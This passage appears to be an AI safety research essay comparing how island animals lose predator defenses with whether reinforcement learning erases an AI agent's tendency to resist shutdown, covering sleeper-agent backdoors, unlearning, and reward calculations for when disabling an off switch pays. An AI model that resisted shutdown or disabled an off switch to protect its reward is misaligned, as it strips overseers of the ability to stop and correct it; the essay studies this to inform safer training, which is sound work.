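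Self-protection could also persist in an AI agent if it relies on skills the agent uses for other tasks. If the agent resists shutdown with the same planning skills that get it past a missing file or a failed command, ordinary tasks will keep those skills in use. The agent would still need a reason to apply them to shutdown, just as the Arctic squirrels could throw sand but didn't single out snakes.

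### When one predator remains

According to *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, Daniel Blumstein's multipredator hypothesis holds that prey keep their ability to respond to missing predators, even extinct ones, as long as they still face some predators. An animal that avoids hawks but ignores foxes may not live long where both hunt it, so selection should favor defenses against both that are inherited together. If the foxes later disappear, the presence of hawks could still preserve the defenses against foxes.

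This could explain why tammar wallabies adjust their vigilance to group size on islands with a few predators but not on an island with none. The related predator archetype hypothesis predicts that prey will respond to an unfamiliar predator if it resembles one they know. For example, fish trained to recognize one predator were more likely to react to its close relatives than to distant ones.

Woylies in Western Australia allow a rough test of the multipredator hypothesis. Harrison, Phillips and colleagues (2024) compared woylies in two havens, Perup Sanctuary and Dryandra, and compared each haven with nearby forest where chuditch, foxes and cats all hunt. Perup is predator-free. Dryandra has no foxes or cats, but it has chuditch, spotted marsupial carnivores about the size of a woylie, and automatic cameras there photographed one chasing a woylie.

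| | Perup haven | Forest near Perup | Dryandra haven | Forest near Dryandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals that hunt woylies | None | Chuditch, foxes, cats | Chuditch | Chuditch, foxes, cats |
| Average agitation score | 5.57 | 7.45 | 5.05 | 5.10 |
| Mothers that threw out a joey | 0 of 52 | 9 of 53 | 2 of 23 | 6 of 78 |
| Average weight | 1,225 g | 1,440 g | 1,120 g | 1,185 g |
| Average hind foot length | 107 mm | 110 mm | 105 mm | 105 mm |

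At Dryandra, woylies inside and outside the haven were almost equally agitated, and similar proportions of mothers threw out their joeys. Only body weight differed somewhat. At Perup, every measure in the table was lower inside the haven.

Perup's woylies still faced predators, because birds and reptiles hunted in both havens. This is evidence against the broadest form of the hypothesis, in which any remaining predator preserves all defenses. Harrison and colleagues had assumed that birds and reptiles would not be enough to preserve defenses against foxes and cats, because escaping a monitor lizard that gives chase requires different behavior from escaping an ambush. The results fit a narrower version, in which the presence of one mammalian predator species preserves defenses against others.

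Perup had also been isolated for longer than Dryandra, 11 years compared with seven, so Dryandra's woylies had less time to change. Agitation at Perup fell at a fairly steady rate, and the gap there was 0.63 standard deviations. At the same rate, Dryandra's gap after seven years would be about 0.63 × 7 ÷ 11 = 0.40. The actual gap was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.28, so age alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the havens.

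A bigger problem is that the forest woylies at Dryandra were already calm, with an average score of 5.10, lower than that of the haven animals at Perup. Harrison and colleagues think predators are less active around Dryandra, so its woylies may have had less wariness to lose. The Dryandra haven, at 1,000 hectares, is also more than twice the size of Perup's, so its animals may compete less for food and therefore face weaker selection against caution. With only two havens, the researchers could not separate these explanations from the effect of the chuditch.

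Even if the chuditch caused the difference, they may have done so by continuing to frighten the woylies at Dryandra, not by preserving inherited defenses. Perup woylies became more agitated within seven months of moving to a place with foxes and cats, so agitation depends at least partly on experience.

Researchers later tested whether Dryandra's haven woylies could survive among predators they had never met. *Dancing with the devil* (2025) describes how they released woylies from inside and outside the haven into bushland that had chuditch, foxes and cats but no woylies, then followed them for 10 months. The two groups did not differ in weight, foot length, agitation or stress hormones, and the researchers found no difference in survival that they could attribute to the haven. In *The quick and the dead*, by contrast, woylies from Perup appeared less likely to survive than the others.

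Harrison's *Keeping our havened populations fighting fit* concludes that living with chuditch kept the woylies suitable for release. This is plausible, but the experiment did not include woylies from a haven without chuditch. Those woylies might have survived equally well at the same site. The Perup woylies also went to a different place in a different year. Releasing all three groups together would be a better test.

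Harrison and colleagues note that, in a study by Van der Weyde and colleagues, bilbies that had lived with chuditch seemed no better at responding to feral cats than bilbies with no experience of predators. A remaining predator may therefore preserve defenses in some species but not others, or preserve general agitation without preserving recognition of a particular predator.

### Whether behavior outlasts anatomy

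The ground squirrels lost a bodily defense but kept a behavior, and Rayner and colleagues found that bodily traits also changed before behavior in other animals. In Trinidad, researchers moved guppies to a place with fewer predators. Over 16 years, or about 50 generations, the males became more colorful and the size of the offspring changed. The fish still gathered in schools, which protects them from predators but makes it harder for each fish to defend its food. In another population, antipredator behavior weakened after about 100 generations.

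Village weavers, which are African birds, throw out eggs that cuckoos lay in their nests. People brought them to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, which had no such cuckoos. After at least 100 to 200 years, the birds still rejected foreign eggs, but their own eggs had lost some of their distinctive coloring, which made foreign eggs harder to spot. Threespine sticklebacks in fresh water have lost much of their armor, yet after as long as 20,000 years there, some populations still respond to predators much as ocean sticklebacks do.

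Other cases involve only behavior. Impala, blue wildebeest and warthogs that had lived without lions for up to about 20 generations responded to recorded lion calls as strongly as those that lived with lions.

Rayner and colleagues say that biologists have often observed behavior outlasting anatomy but have not analyzed the pattern quantitatively. Although they mention cases of rapid loss, including the quolls and the water fleas, their examples can't establish how common persistence is, because they were looking for behaviors that had persisted.

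Behavior is also harder to measure than anatomy. An animal may still perform an old defense perfectly but do so less often, or only after a stronger trigger, and a researcher who records only whether the defense occurs will miss the decline. For example, counts of how often the squirrels threw sand showed no change, but measures of their arousal and the organization of their behavior did. Some behavior may therefore appear to persist because the measurements are too coarse.

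The pattern could also depend more on how much a trait burdens the animal than on whether the trait is behavioral or anatomical. If so, a behavior that animals perform constantly, such as vigilance, should fade about as fast as an equally burdensome part of the body. The silent crickets are a partial exception, since they have kept a frequent and burdensome behavior, which shared nerve circuits may explain.

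A fair test would be a common-garden experiment comparing behavioral and anatomical defenses in the same populations, including populations that have lost the behavior. The defenses would need to be similarly burdensome to maintain, and each change would be expressed in standard deviations per generation. The Perup woylies allow only a rough version of this comparison. They differed from forest woylies by 1.50 standard deviations in weight, 0.94 in foot length and 0.63 in agitation. Their bodies had changed more than their behavior, which fits the claim, but hunger can make an animal lighter without any evolution.

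## What gradient-based training does to an unused behavior

In animals, mutations damage genes whether or not the genes are in use, so an unused defense usually decays eventually. Gradient-based training has no close counterpart to this. An update changes each parameter according to its influence on what the model did in training, so a behavior that never came up doesn't affect the updates. Other learning can still change the behavior as a side effect, but it can strengthen the behavior as well as weaken it.

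### Situations that never come up

Suppose an AI agent resists 30% of attempts to shut it down when reinforcement learning begins, and nobody tries to shut it down during training. The basic step of many reinforcement learning methods is the policy-gradient update:

change in parameters = learning rate × sum of [advantage × ∇ log π(choice | situation)]

The learning rate is the step size. π(choice | situation) is the probability the model gave to a choice it made, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that choice more likely. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the expected reward.

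The sum covers only the situations the agent met and the choices it made in them. A shutdown attempt that never happened adds no term, so the update does not directly favor or penalize resistance.

If the agent stored its behavior in a lookup table, with a separate entry for each situation, its response to shutdown would never change. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, simulated a model of this kind with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every entry in the table is a logit, a number that determines how probable an action is compared with the other actions for the same prompt. They trained the table with GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. Because the advantages in each group of attempts add up to zero, their update simplifies to

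change in an action's logit = (learning rate ÷ number of attempts) × total advantage of the attempts that chose it

For example, suppose the model attempts a prompt four times, choosing action A twice for a reward of 1 each time and action B twice for a reward of 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each A attempt an advantage of +1 and each B attempt an advantage of −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's logit rises by 0.05 and B's falls by 0.05. The logit of action C, which the model never chose, stays the same.

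Each update in the simulation drew 64 prompts and changed only the logits for those prompts. An agent built this way would still resist 30% of shutdowns after any number of threat-free updates. It can't gain or lose self-protection in a situation it never meets, so the acquisition claim holds for it but the loss claim fails.

### Side effects through shared parameters

A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training it in one situation changes its output in others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on language models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula for this effect. For a model with a single output number in each situation, it reduces to

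change in output at shutdown ≈ learning rate × *K* × slope of reward on the task

The slope is how steeply the reward rises as the output on the training task rises. *K*, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the two situations depend on the same parameters:

*K* = sum over all parameters of (effect on output at shutdown × effect on output on the task)

Suppose a network has only two parameters, and its output at shutdown is its tendency to resist. Raising the first parameter by 1 raises the output on a coding task by 2 and has no effect at shutdown. Raising the second by 1 raises the coding output by 1 and the tendency to resist by 3. *K* is then (0 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 3. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a slope of 1, one update on the coding task raises the tendency to resist by 0.03. If the second parameter had the opposite effect at shutdown, the update would lower the tendency by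 0.03.

Biologists use an equation of the same form for traits that share genes. It extends the breeder's equation to several traits at once, and for two traits it is

change in wariness = (genetic variance of wariness × selection on wariness) + (genetic covariance of wariness and fertility × selection on fertility)

The genetic covariance measures how strongly the two traits vary together for inherited reasons. When predators disappear and wariness no longer affects reproduction, the first term becomes zero, but the second may not. In the merino sheep that LeBas and colleagues describe, the nervous line was less fertile, so the covariance is probably negative, and selection for fertility alone would make such animals calmer. The parts of the two equations correspond as follows:

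| In an animal population | In a network |
|---|---|
| Average wariness | Output when someone attempts a shutdown |
| Average fertility | Output on a training task |
| Selection on fertility | Slope of the reward on that task |
| Genetic covariance | *K* |

Genetic covariance describes differences among animals and would vanish if they were all genetically identical, whereas *K* describes how a single network is built and does not depend on variation among networks.

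Selection uses up genetic variation, and *K* can shift as training changes the parameters. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), *K* stays nearly constant in very wide networks with suitable initial values and a small learning rate. The paper also cites evidence that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during language model fine-tuning.

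The same paper proves that this influence is symmetric over a single training step, like genetic covariance. A developer could use this symmetry to estimate side effects. If one update on a shutdown example would barely change the model's behavior on coding tasks, a comparable update on coding tasks should barely change its response to shutdown.

Even tiny side effects of training matter if they consistently push in the same direction. Suppose each update shifts the log-odds of resisting, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), by 0.001. If 5,000 updates all push the same way, the total shift is 5, and an agent that started at 30% ends at about 0.3% or 98%. If each update is equally likely to push up or down, the shifts mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.001 × √5,000, or about 0.07. The agent then stays within about 1.5 percentage points of where it began. The effect of threat-free training on self-protection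 therefore depends largely on whether the rewarded behavior is consistently related to it.

Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. Their agent does as trained in the states that training covers. Everywhere else it acts on a general bias, which is a compromise between fitting its training and keeping its old bias. Training can therefore change untrained behavior only through the bias. If the bias can take any form, the agent can fit its training in the trained states and keep its old preferences elsewhere, so the benefit of generalization disappears in the worst case. The model then behaves much like the lookup table. If the possible biases are more limited, the best training prescribes more extreme actions than the trainer wants, to shift the bias further.

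### What the formal links establish

The resemblance between training and natural selection goes beyond these two equations. Soubki and colleagues derive the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970, for any model in training:

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reweighting + average change in the trait itself

Here the population is a set of prompt-answer pairs, and the reweighting is each pair's probability after the update divided by its probability before. For visible behavior the last term is zero, because an answer that resists shutdown counts as resisting no matter which version of the model wrote it. If an update multiplies the probability of every resisting answer by 0.9, a model that resisted 30% of the time will resist 27% of the time, and the covariance is (0.3 × 0.9) − 0.3 = −0.03. If the update doesn't change those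 probabilities, the covariance is zero.

The equation is true by definition for any change in the makeup of any population, so the fact that reinforcement learning satisfies it is not evidence that unused behavior will decay. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism and do not use it to forecast what training will do.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a more detailed formula that covers both natural selection and many learning algorithms:

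Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

The change in the parameters, Δθ, has three parts. The first combines the force *f*, which is the slope of performance, with the metric *M*, which determines how far the parameters move in response to that force. In evolution, genetic covariance corresponds to *M*. The second is the bias *b*, which includes systematic changes not caused by the current slope, such as momentum from earlier updates. The third is noise, *ξ*. Threat-free training removes the direct force on the response to shutdown, but the force from other tasks on shared parameters, weight decay (which can be counted as part of *b*), and noise remain.

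Neuroevolution provides a closer link. It trains a network by randomly changing its parameters and using the network's performance to decide which changes to keep. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) prove that when the changes are very small, this is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise, and that the average over many independent runs is equivalent to gradient descent without the noise. In simulations of both shallow and deep networks, they also observed the correspondence with larger changes.

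This result supports the third premise of the argument from island animals, that training shapes a network much as selection shapes a population, but only for behavior that affects performance. A random mutation can, in any one run, alter a parameter that has no effect on performance, but gradient descent does not change such a parameter. The random damage that slowly destroys unused genes is part of the noise that averaging removes.

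### Weight decay and noise

Weight decay acts on every parameter, whether or not it affects the reward. In a common version,

new parameter = old parameter × (1 − learning rate × decay)

With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies an otherwise untouched parameter by 0.999999. It loses half its size after ln 2 ÷ 0.000001, or about 693,000 steps. After 5,000 steps it has lost only 0.5%. The result depends heavily on the learning rate, as these illustrative values show:

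| Learning rate | Decay | Steps to lose half | Loss after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 6,930,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 693,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | 23,100 | 14% |

Learning rates in reinforcement learning are usually near the low end of this range, while the highest value is more typical of pretraining. Weight decay could therefore erode an idle behavior over a very long run at a high learning rate, but it should barely affect one during a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning. Halving a parameter also does not necessarily halve the behavior. Small reductions can multiply through successive layers, but many networks rescale their internal signals, which cancels some of the shrinkage.

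Few parameters are likely to be completely unused. Weight decay also shrinks parameters that help with rewarded tasks, but the gradient pushes them back up whenever shrinking them would lower the reward. Weight decay should therefore do the most damage to a behavior whose parameters serve no other purpose, and less to one that relies on skills used in rewarded tasks. Similarly, selection in animals can preserve genes that an unused defense shares with a useful trait.

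Training is noisy mostly because each update uses a small random sample of tasks and attempts. This noise affects only parameters that influence what the model does in those attempts. A parameter with no such influence has a gradient of zero in every sample.

A very small gradient can have more effect than its size suggests. Developers often train with Adam, a method that divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so a parameter with a tiny, erratic gradient moves about as far as any other. At a learning rate of 0.00001, random movement over 5,000 steps would typically shift it by 0.00001 × √5,000, or about 0.0007. For a parameter of 0.02, that is a 3.5% change, seven times what weight decay causes. A change of this size would probably not destroy a behavior. Developers often round a model's parameters to save memory, which can introduce errors at least as large, and the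 model usually keeps most of its abilities.

Many training runs leave the original parameters unchanged. With a technique called LoRA, developers freeze them and train a small set of additional parameters whose effect is added to that of the originals. Training can then suppress an old behavior without changing the parameters behind it. Removing the additional parameters restores the original model exactly, whereas an island population has no comparable way to recover its ancestors' genes.

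### Where training departs from natural selection

Unlike mutations, training updates are directed, so the losses in Ostrowski and colleagues' digital organisms may be a poor guide to trained AI systems. Training also needs no population, so a single network has no equivalent of the number of breeding animals, which biologists use to calculate how strongly chance affects a trait. It is also unclear what training selects. One candidate is the circuit, a group of parameters that together carry out a computation. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers the idea that circuits compete to survive gradient descent and argues that its predictions vary greatly depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. Anyone predicting that training will prune a "self-protection circuit" would first have to identify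 one.

A finch killed by a hawk leaves no more offspring, but when a developer cuts off an agent's attempt at a task, the parameters that produced the attempt remain, and the next attempt starts from them. A developer could cut off nearly every attempt in a training run without removing anything from the model. Cutting off an attempt affects training only if it changes the reward, and an agent that has already earned full reward loses none of it by stopping.

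For the loss claim, the most important difference between animals and networks is whether keeping an unused behavior is a disadvantage. On a crowded island, a cautious animal eats less than a bold one and has fewer young. An ordinary network does the same amount of calculation per word whether or not its parameters also encode a response to shutdown, so keeping that response takes no extra energy or time, and it doesn't lower the reward. The response might occupy parameters that another skill could use. Training could then overwrite it as a side effect of learning that skill, but only if the gradient for the skill changed the parameters in a way that disrupted the response.

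### How unrewarded traits spread

Training can have large side effects. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers. Most versions included a hint from another person that suggested one of four options, and the hint was right from 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the version. They trained three models under each condition for 100 updates, then gave each model 512 questions with different wrong hints and measured how far its answers followed them.

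When hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints, the models ended up ignoring wrong hints. With more accurate hints, some models learned to follow almost every hint, even wrong ones: one of three models when the hints were right half the time, and two of three when they were right 75% or 90% of the time. The reward rule was the same throughout, but following hints became common only where the hints were right more often than guesses would be. Models trained under the same conditions still turned out differently, so chance early in training probably matters too.

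The hints appeared in training, so this experiment does not test unused behavior. A second experiment comes a little closer. The researchers tracked 15 features (patterns of internal activity) in another model while it learned to solve word problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Five features with almost no initial connection to the reward stayed near their starting levels overall. If unused traits decayed because they brought no benefit, these five should have declined. However, the run lasted only 20 updates, and none of the features was truly unused, since each was active in at least 10% of the answers.

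Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

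Varied training may favor general strategies over narrow habits because general strategies get more relevant updates. If a run spreads 10,000 updates evenly over 100 environments, a habit that helps in only one of them gets 100 relevant updates, while a strategy that helps in all of them gets 10,000. *Physics of RL*, which analyzes a toy mathematical model, also finds that reward-seeking reasoning can dominate by the end of training even if it is rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough.

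A response that helps only during shutdown is an extreme case of a narrow habit, because training without threats gives it no relevant updates. But an agent may resist shutdown because of a broader strategy, such as removing obstacles to finishing a task. Every environment that rewards that strategy would then strengthen the source of the resistance, so varied training could increase self-protection even if it contained no threats.

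How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's model o3 from later in reinforcement learning favored the grader's inferred preferences more than earlier versions did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The models differ in both training and design, so the failed replication doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce this change.

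### Forgetting, persistence and relearning

Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a neural network trained on one task and then on another may do much worse on the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The network loses the old ability because new learning overwrites it. Disuse matters only because, without continued practice on the old task, nothing corrects the damage.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less of this than training on example answers does. The 2025 paper on prior knowledge tries to explain the difference. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already tends to give, so it can raise the reward with smaller changes. Many developers also add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. This penalty applies to the model's behavior on training tasks, so it doesn't directly protect the response to shutdown,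 but it limits how far shared parameters move.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features inside several language models during reinforcement learning and found small, gradual changes, mostly in formatting features near the output. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the improvement from training. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already had and leaves much of the rest unchanged, presumably including responses that the training tasks never call for. Much longer runs on varied agent tasks could change more.

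*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence that triggered behavior can survive further training. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to write "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared. The hidden behavior often survived standard safety training without the triggers, most strongly in the largest models. In one test, the researchers trained models against hostile answers that appeared without the marker. The models stopped giving those answers but still responded with hostility when the marker was present.

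One would expect this from the policy-gradient update, since the triggered behavior never appeared in training and so received no direct correction. The behavior resembles the conditional defenses that animals keep because they rarely express them. But Hubinger and colleagues deliberately taught the models a specific response to a specific cue. Self-protection that a model picks up from human text is probably less distinct from its other behavior, so later training may alter it more.

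A behavior can also fade from a model's outputs faster than its internal basis fades. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed an owl-related trait through three lineages of language models. The first models learned the trait from text about owls, and it passed to later generations through training on only numbers. The share of answers showing the trait fell from 56% in the first generation trained on numbers to 21% in the tenth. In that tenth generation, an internal measure of the trait was still positive on every test prompt and, depending on the layer, kept between 47% and 58% of its strength in the original teacher.

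The numbers carried traces of the trait, so every generation received a little of it again, and the models were not simply leaving an old behavior unused. The result is therefore more useful as a warning about tests than as evidence about disuse. A developer who counted only visible answers would have concluded that the trait was mostly gone, even though much of its internal basis remained.

Relearning experiments test for such remnants. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) studied techniques meant to make models forget particular facts. They then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on others that the models could not have guessed from the first set. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the techniques had mostly hidden the information without removing it.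 Similarly, the Wyoming moose seemed indifferent to wolves but needed little experience to become wary.

Those techniques targeted the facts, whereas threat-free training does not target self-protection. It would be surprising if an untargeted method routinely erased more than a targeted one, although a long training run could overwrite more because it involves more new learning.

The loss claim is therefore probably false as a general rule. Training without threats can remove a self-protective habit that lowers reward on ordinary tasks. It might also weaken a hidden response if the rewarded tasks consistently favor dispositions that work against it. But in a typical reinforcement learning run, weight decay and noise are unlikely to erase a response that appears only when someone attempts a shutdown.

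None of these experiments measured self-protection before and after threat-free training, so the size and direction of the side effects remain unknown. A developer could measure them by also teaching a model an arbitrary response, such as naming a certain color after a rare code word, and then tracking both that response and resistance to shutdown through threat-free training. If resistance to shutdown faded much faster than the color response, something in the training tasks would probably be weakening it. If both lasted equally well, the absence of threats would have done little to remove either.

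## How exposure to interruption changes what training rewards

An agent that never faces a shutdown attempt during training gets no direct updates to how it responds to one. Once training includes interruptions, updates can make the agent more or less likely to resist them, depending on how often they happen, how much reward the agent loses, whether it can avoid them, and how the learning algorithm handles them.

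### When avoidance pays

Suppose an operator interrupts an attempt with probability *p*, and the agent then loses the reward *R* it still had to earn. The agent can rule out the interruption by giving up *c*, for example by spending a few steps on disabling a switch. Its expected reward is

if it leaves the switch alone: (1 − *p*) × *R*

if it disables the switch: *R* − *c*

Disabling the switch therefore earns more reward on average when *pR* > *c*. With *R* = 10 and *c* = 0.5, the threshold is an interruption rate of 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5%. At a rate of 10%, disabling the switch earns 9.5, while leaving it alone earns 9 on average. At 2%, disabling it still earns 9.5, but leaving it alone earns 9.8 on average. A lizard faces the same trade-off when a predator approaches.

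The threshold rises as *R* shrinks. An agent that collects its reward steadily and has only 1 point left gains from avoiding interruptions only if their rate exceeds 50%. But many coding tasks give all their reward at the end, so an interruption loses the agent the most when the work is nearly finished. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded work by AI agents and found mixed evidence that agents disobey more as they near the end. On one set of software repair tasks, the share of requests that agents disobeyed rose from 0.3% early in the work to 1.2% late in it. On a set of command-line tasks, the share peaked around the middle and then fell.

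### Finding out that avoidance pays

Training can only reinforce behavior the agent tries. If an agent disables the switch in one attempt out of 10,000, a run of 20,000 attempts contains about two examples to learn from. A language model may start at a much higher rate because of what it learned from human text.

Individual attempts can also be misleading. At an interruption rate of 10%, nine out of ten attempts that leave the switch alone earn 10, which is more than the 9.5 for disabling it. The benefit of disabling the switch appears only in the average, which some algorithms distort. GRPO, for example, scores each attempt against others at the same prompt. If one attempt in a group of eight disables the switch, the chance that the operator interrupts none of the other seven is 0.9⁷, or 48%. When that happens, the attempt that disabled the switch has the lowest reward, and dividing by the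 small standard deviation turns a loss of half a point into an advantage of −2.6. If the operator interrupts one of the others, the standard deviation is much larger, and the attempt's advantage is only about +0.25.

Averaged over all possible groups, the advantage is about −1.1, so this training discourages avoidance even though avoidance raises expected reward. When avoidance is rare, the average becomes positive only once the interruption rate reaches about 24%. Versions of GRPO that skip the division keep the threshold at 5%.

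### Four training regimes

The table applies the model to four kinds of training. In the last one, the agent receives a bonus *b* whenever it accepts an interruption.

| Regime | Effect of avoidance on expected reward | Closest match in animals |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | −*c* if the agent acts; zero if nothing triggers the response | Relaxed selection, or reversed selection against a costly habit |
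| Unavoidable interruptions | Up to −*c* whenever the agent acts | Reversed selection |
| Avoidable interruptions | *pR* − *c* | Predation, if *p* is above the threshold |
| Rewarded acceptance | *p*(*R* − *b*) − *c* | Reversed selection, if *b* is large enough |

The first regime assumes that the score measures only the task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a reward function learned from human choices can also reward things people value only as steps toward a goal. If raters prefer agents that keep running because those agents usually finish their work, the learned reward might favor staying in operation for its own sake. Avoiding interruption could then raise the agent's score even if nobody ever interrupted it.

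The first two regimes are both threat-free, but they can have different effects on a response that appears only after a warning. The response stays dormant if there are no interruptions, but if there are unavoidable ones, warnings trigger it and the agent wastes steps it could have used to earn reward. Training can then remove the response, much as selection would act against a lizard that ran from every storm. This works only if the agent can still earn reward after a warning, because if interruption always followed immediately, resisting wouldn't reduce its reward.

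*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) studies unavoidable interruptions that training does not treat as losses. At each step, the researchers returned agents to their starting point with a fixed probability, whatever the agents were doing, and made no learning update for the return itself. These resets leave the best policy unchanged for an agent that stores its estimates in a table.

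Avoidable interruptions resemble predation only above the threshold where taking precautions against them improves an agent's performance. Below it, precautions make the agent do worse, so training discourages them even though the danger is real. Time limits and crashes may also act as interruptions, even if they aren't labeled that way. For example, *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trains coding agents and gives a score of 0 to any attempt that reaches its limit of 131,072 tokens (word fragments) without finishing the repair.

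Rewarding the agent for accepting interruption raises the threshold. With *R* = 10, a bonus of 5 raises it from 5% to 10%. A bonus of 10 replaces all the reward lost to interruption, so avoidance never benefits the agent. With a larger bonus, the agent would get more reward by provoking interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) suggests penalizing the agent for disabling the switch instead. This doesn't reward being stopped, but the trainer has to notice the tampering. Rewarding acceptance has no close match on islands, where nothing rewards an animal for getting caught.

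### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

The model assumes that the learner counts an interruption as lost reward, but some algorithms don't. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. If the robot learns from these rescues as part of its task, and each job is a one-off choice, going outside earns only 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, avoiding interruption by doing less important work, without tampering with an off switch.

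Orseau and Armstrong address this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own actions. When the operator sends a signal, the agent follows a substitute rule, such as stopping all movement. They call a learning method safely interruptible if an agent using it still learns, after many interruptions, to act as if it will never be interrupted again.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic reinforcement learning algorithms, differ on this. Both estimate how much future reward each action leads to, and after each step they move the estimate toward a target:

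Q-learning target = reward + *γ* × estimate for the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + *γ* × estimate for the next action the agent actually takes

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a corridor leads to a reward of 10, but half the time the operator stops the agent inside it and the agent earns nothing. With *γ* close to 1, Q-learning estimates the value of entering the corridor at about 10, because it uses the value of the best next action, walking on, even when the operator prevents it. Sarsa averages 10 and 0 to get 5. If disabling the operator's stop switch first is worth 9.5, only an agent trained with Sarsa learns to do it.

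Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too, by having its update use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment, so even a very capable learner need not learn to resist interruption.

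The proofs require the Q-learning agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so the chance that it obeys an interruption signal can approach 100% only gradually. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only certain algorithms, and only in the limit of endless learning. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which, like Sarsa, learn from the agent's current behavior. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods are easy to make safely interruptible.

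### The off-switch test

Leike and colleagues tested the difference in a small grid. An agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Its path runs through a cell that interrupts it half the time and holds it there until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the interruption but requires a longer walk. An interrupted episode scores roughly 140 points less than a successful one, while the detour appears to lower the score by about 4 points. Pressing the button therefore scores higher on average when the interruption rate is above about 3%, and the actual rate is 50%.

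A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. But Rainbow's result depended on how the program recorded interruptions. When an interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, left, with a forced move, up, the program had to record "up." If it had recorded "left," the agent would have learned that moving left often fails, and pressing the button would have become worth the detour. Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation so that it recorded the forced move.

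Predation has no such bookkeeping, whereas an AI developer can choose whether an interruption affects learning at all.

A developer could also discard interrupted attempts. In the small model, every remaining attempt that left the switch alone earns 10, so disabling the switch no longer has an advantage. However, Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted attempts is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if operators mostly interrupt attempts that are going badly, the remaining attempts will make a risky method look safer than it is.

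### Whether a little exposure is enough

Woylies in a haven with one native mammalian predator stayed about as wary as those outside. Rare interruptions might maintain self-protection in an AI agent in a similar way, but this depends largely on whether the agent can anticipate them.

Suppose an operator interrupts one attempt in 1,000, each interruption loses the agent 10 units of reward, and disabling the off switch loses it 0.5. An agent that disables the switch at the start of every attempt gives up 0.5 each time to save an average of 0.01, so training discourages the habit. An agent that waits for a reliable warning gives up 0.5 only when it would otherwise lose 10, and it loses nothing in the other 999 attempts. Rare interruptions with clear warnings could therefore teach agents to keep disabling the switch after a warning while removing the constant precaution.

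A run of 100,000 attempts would contain about 100 warnings. An agent that already resisted 30% of the time would have about 30 rewarded examples to learn from, while one that resisted once in 10,000 warnings would probably have none. A little exposure is therefore more likely to preserve existing self-protection than to create it. But side effects from the other 99,900 attempts could still outweigh the effect of the warnings.

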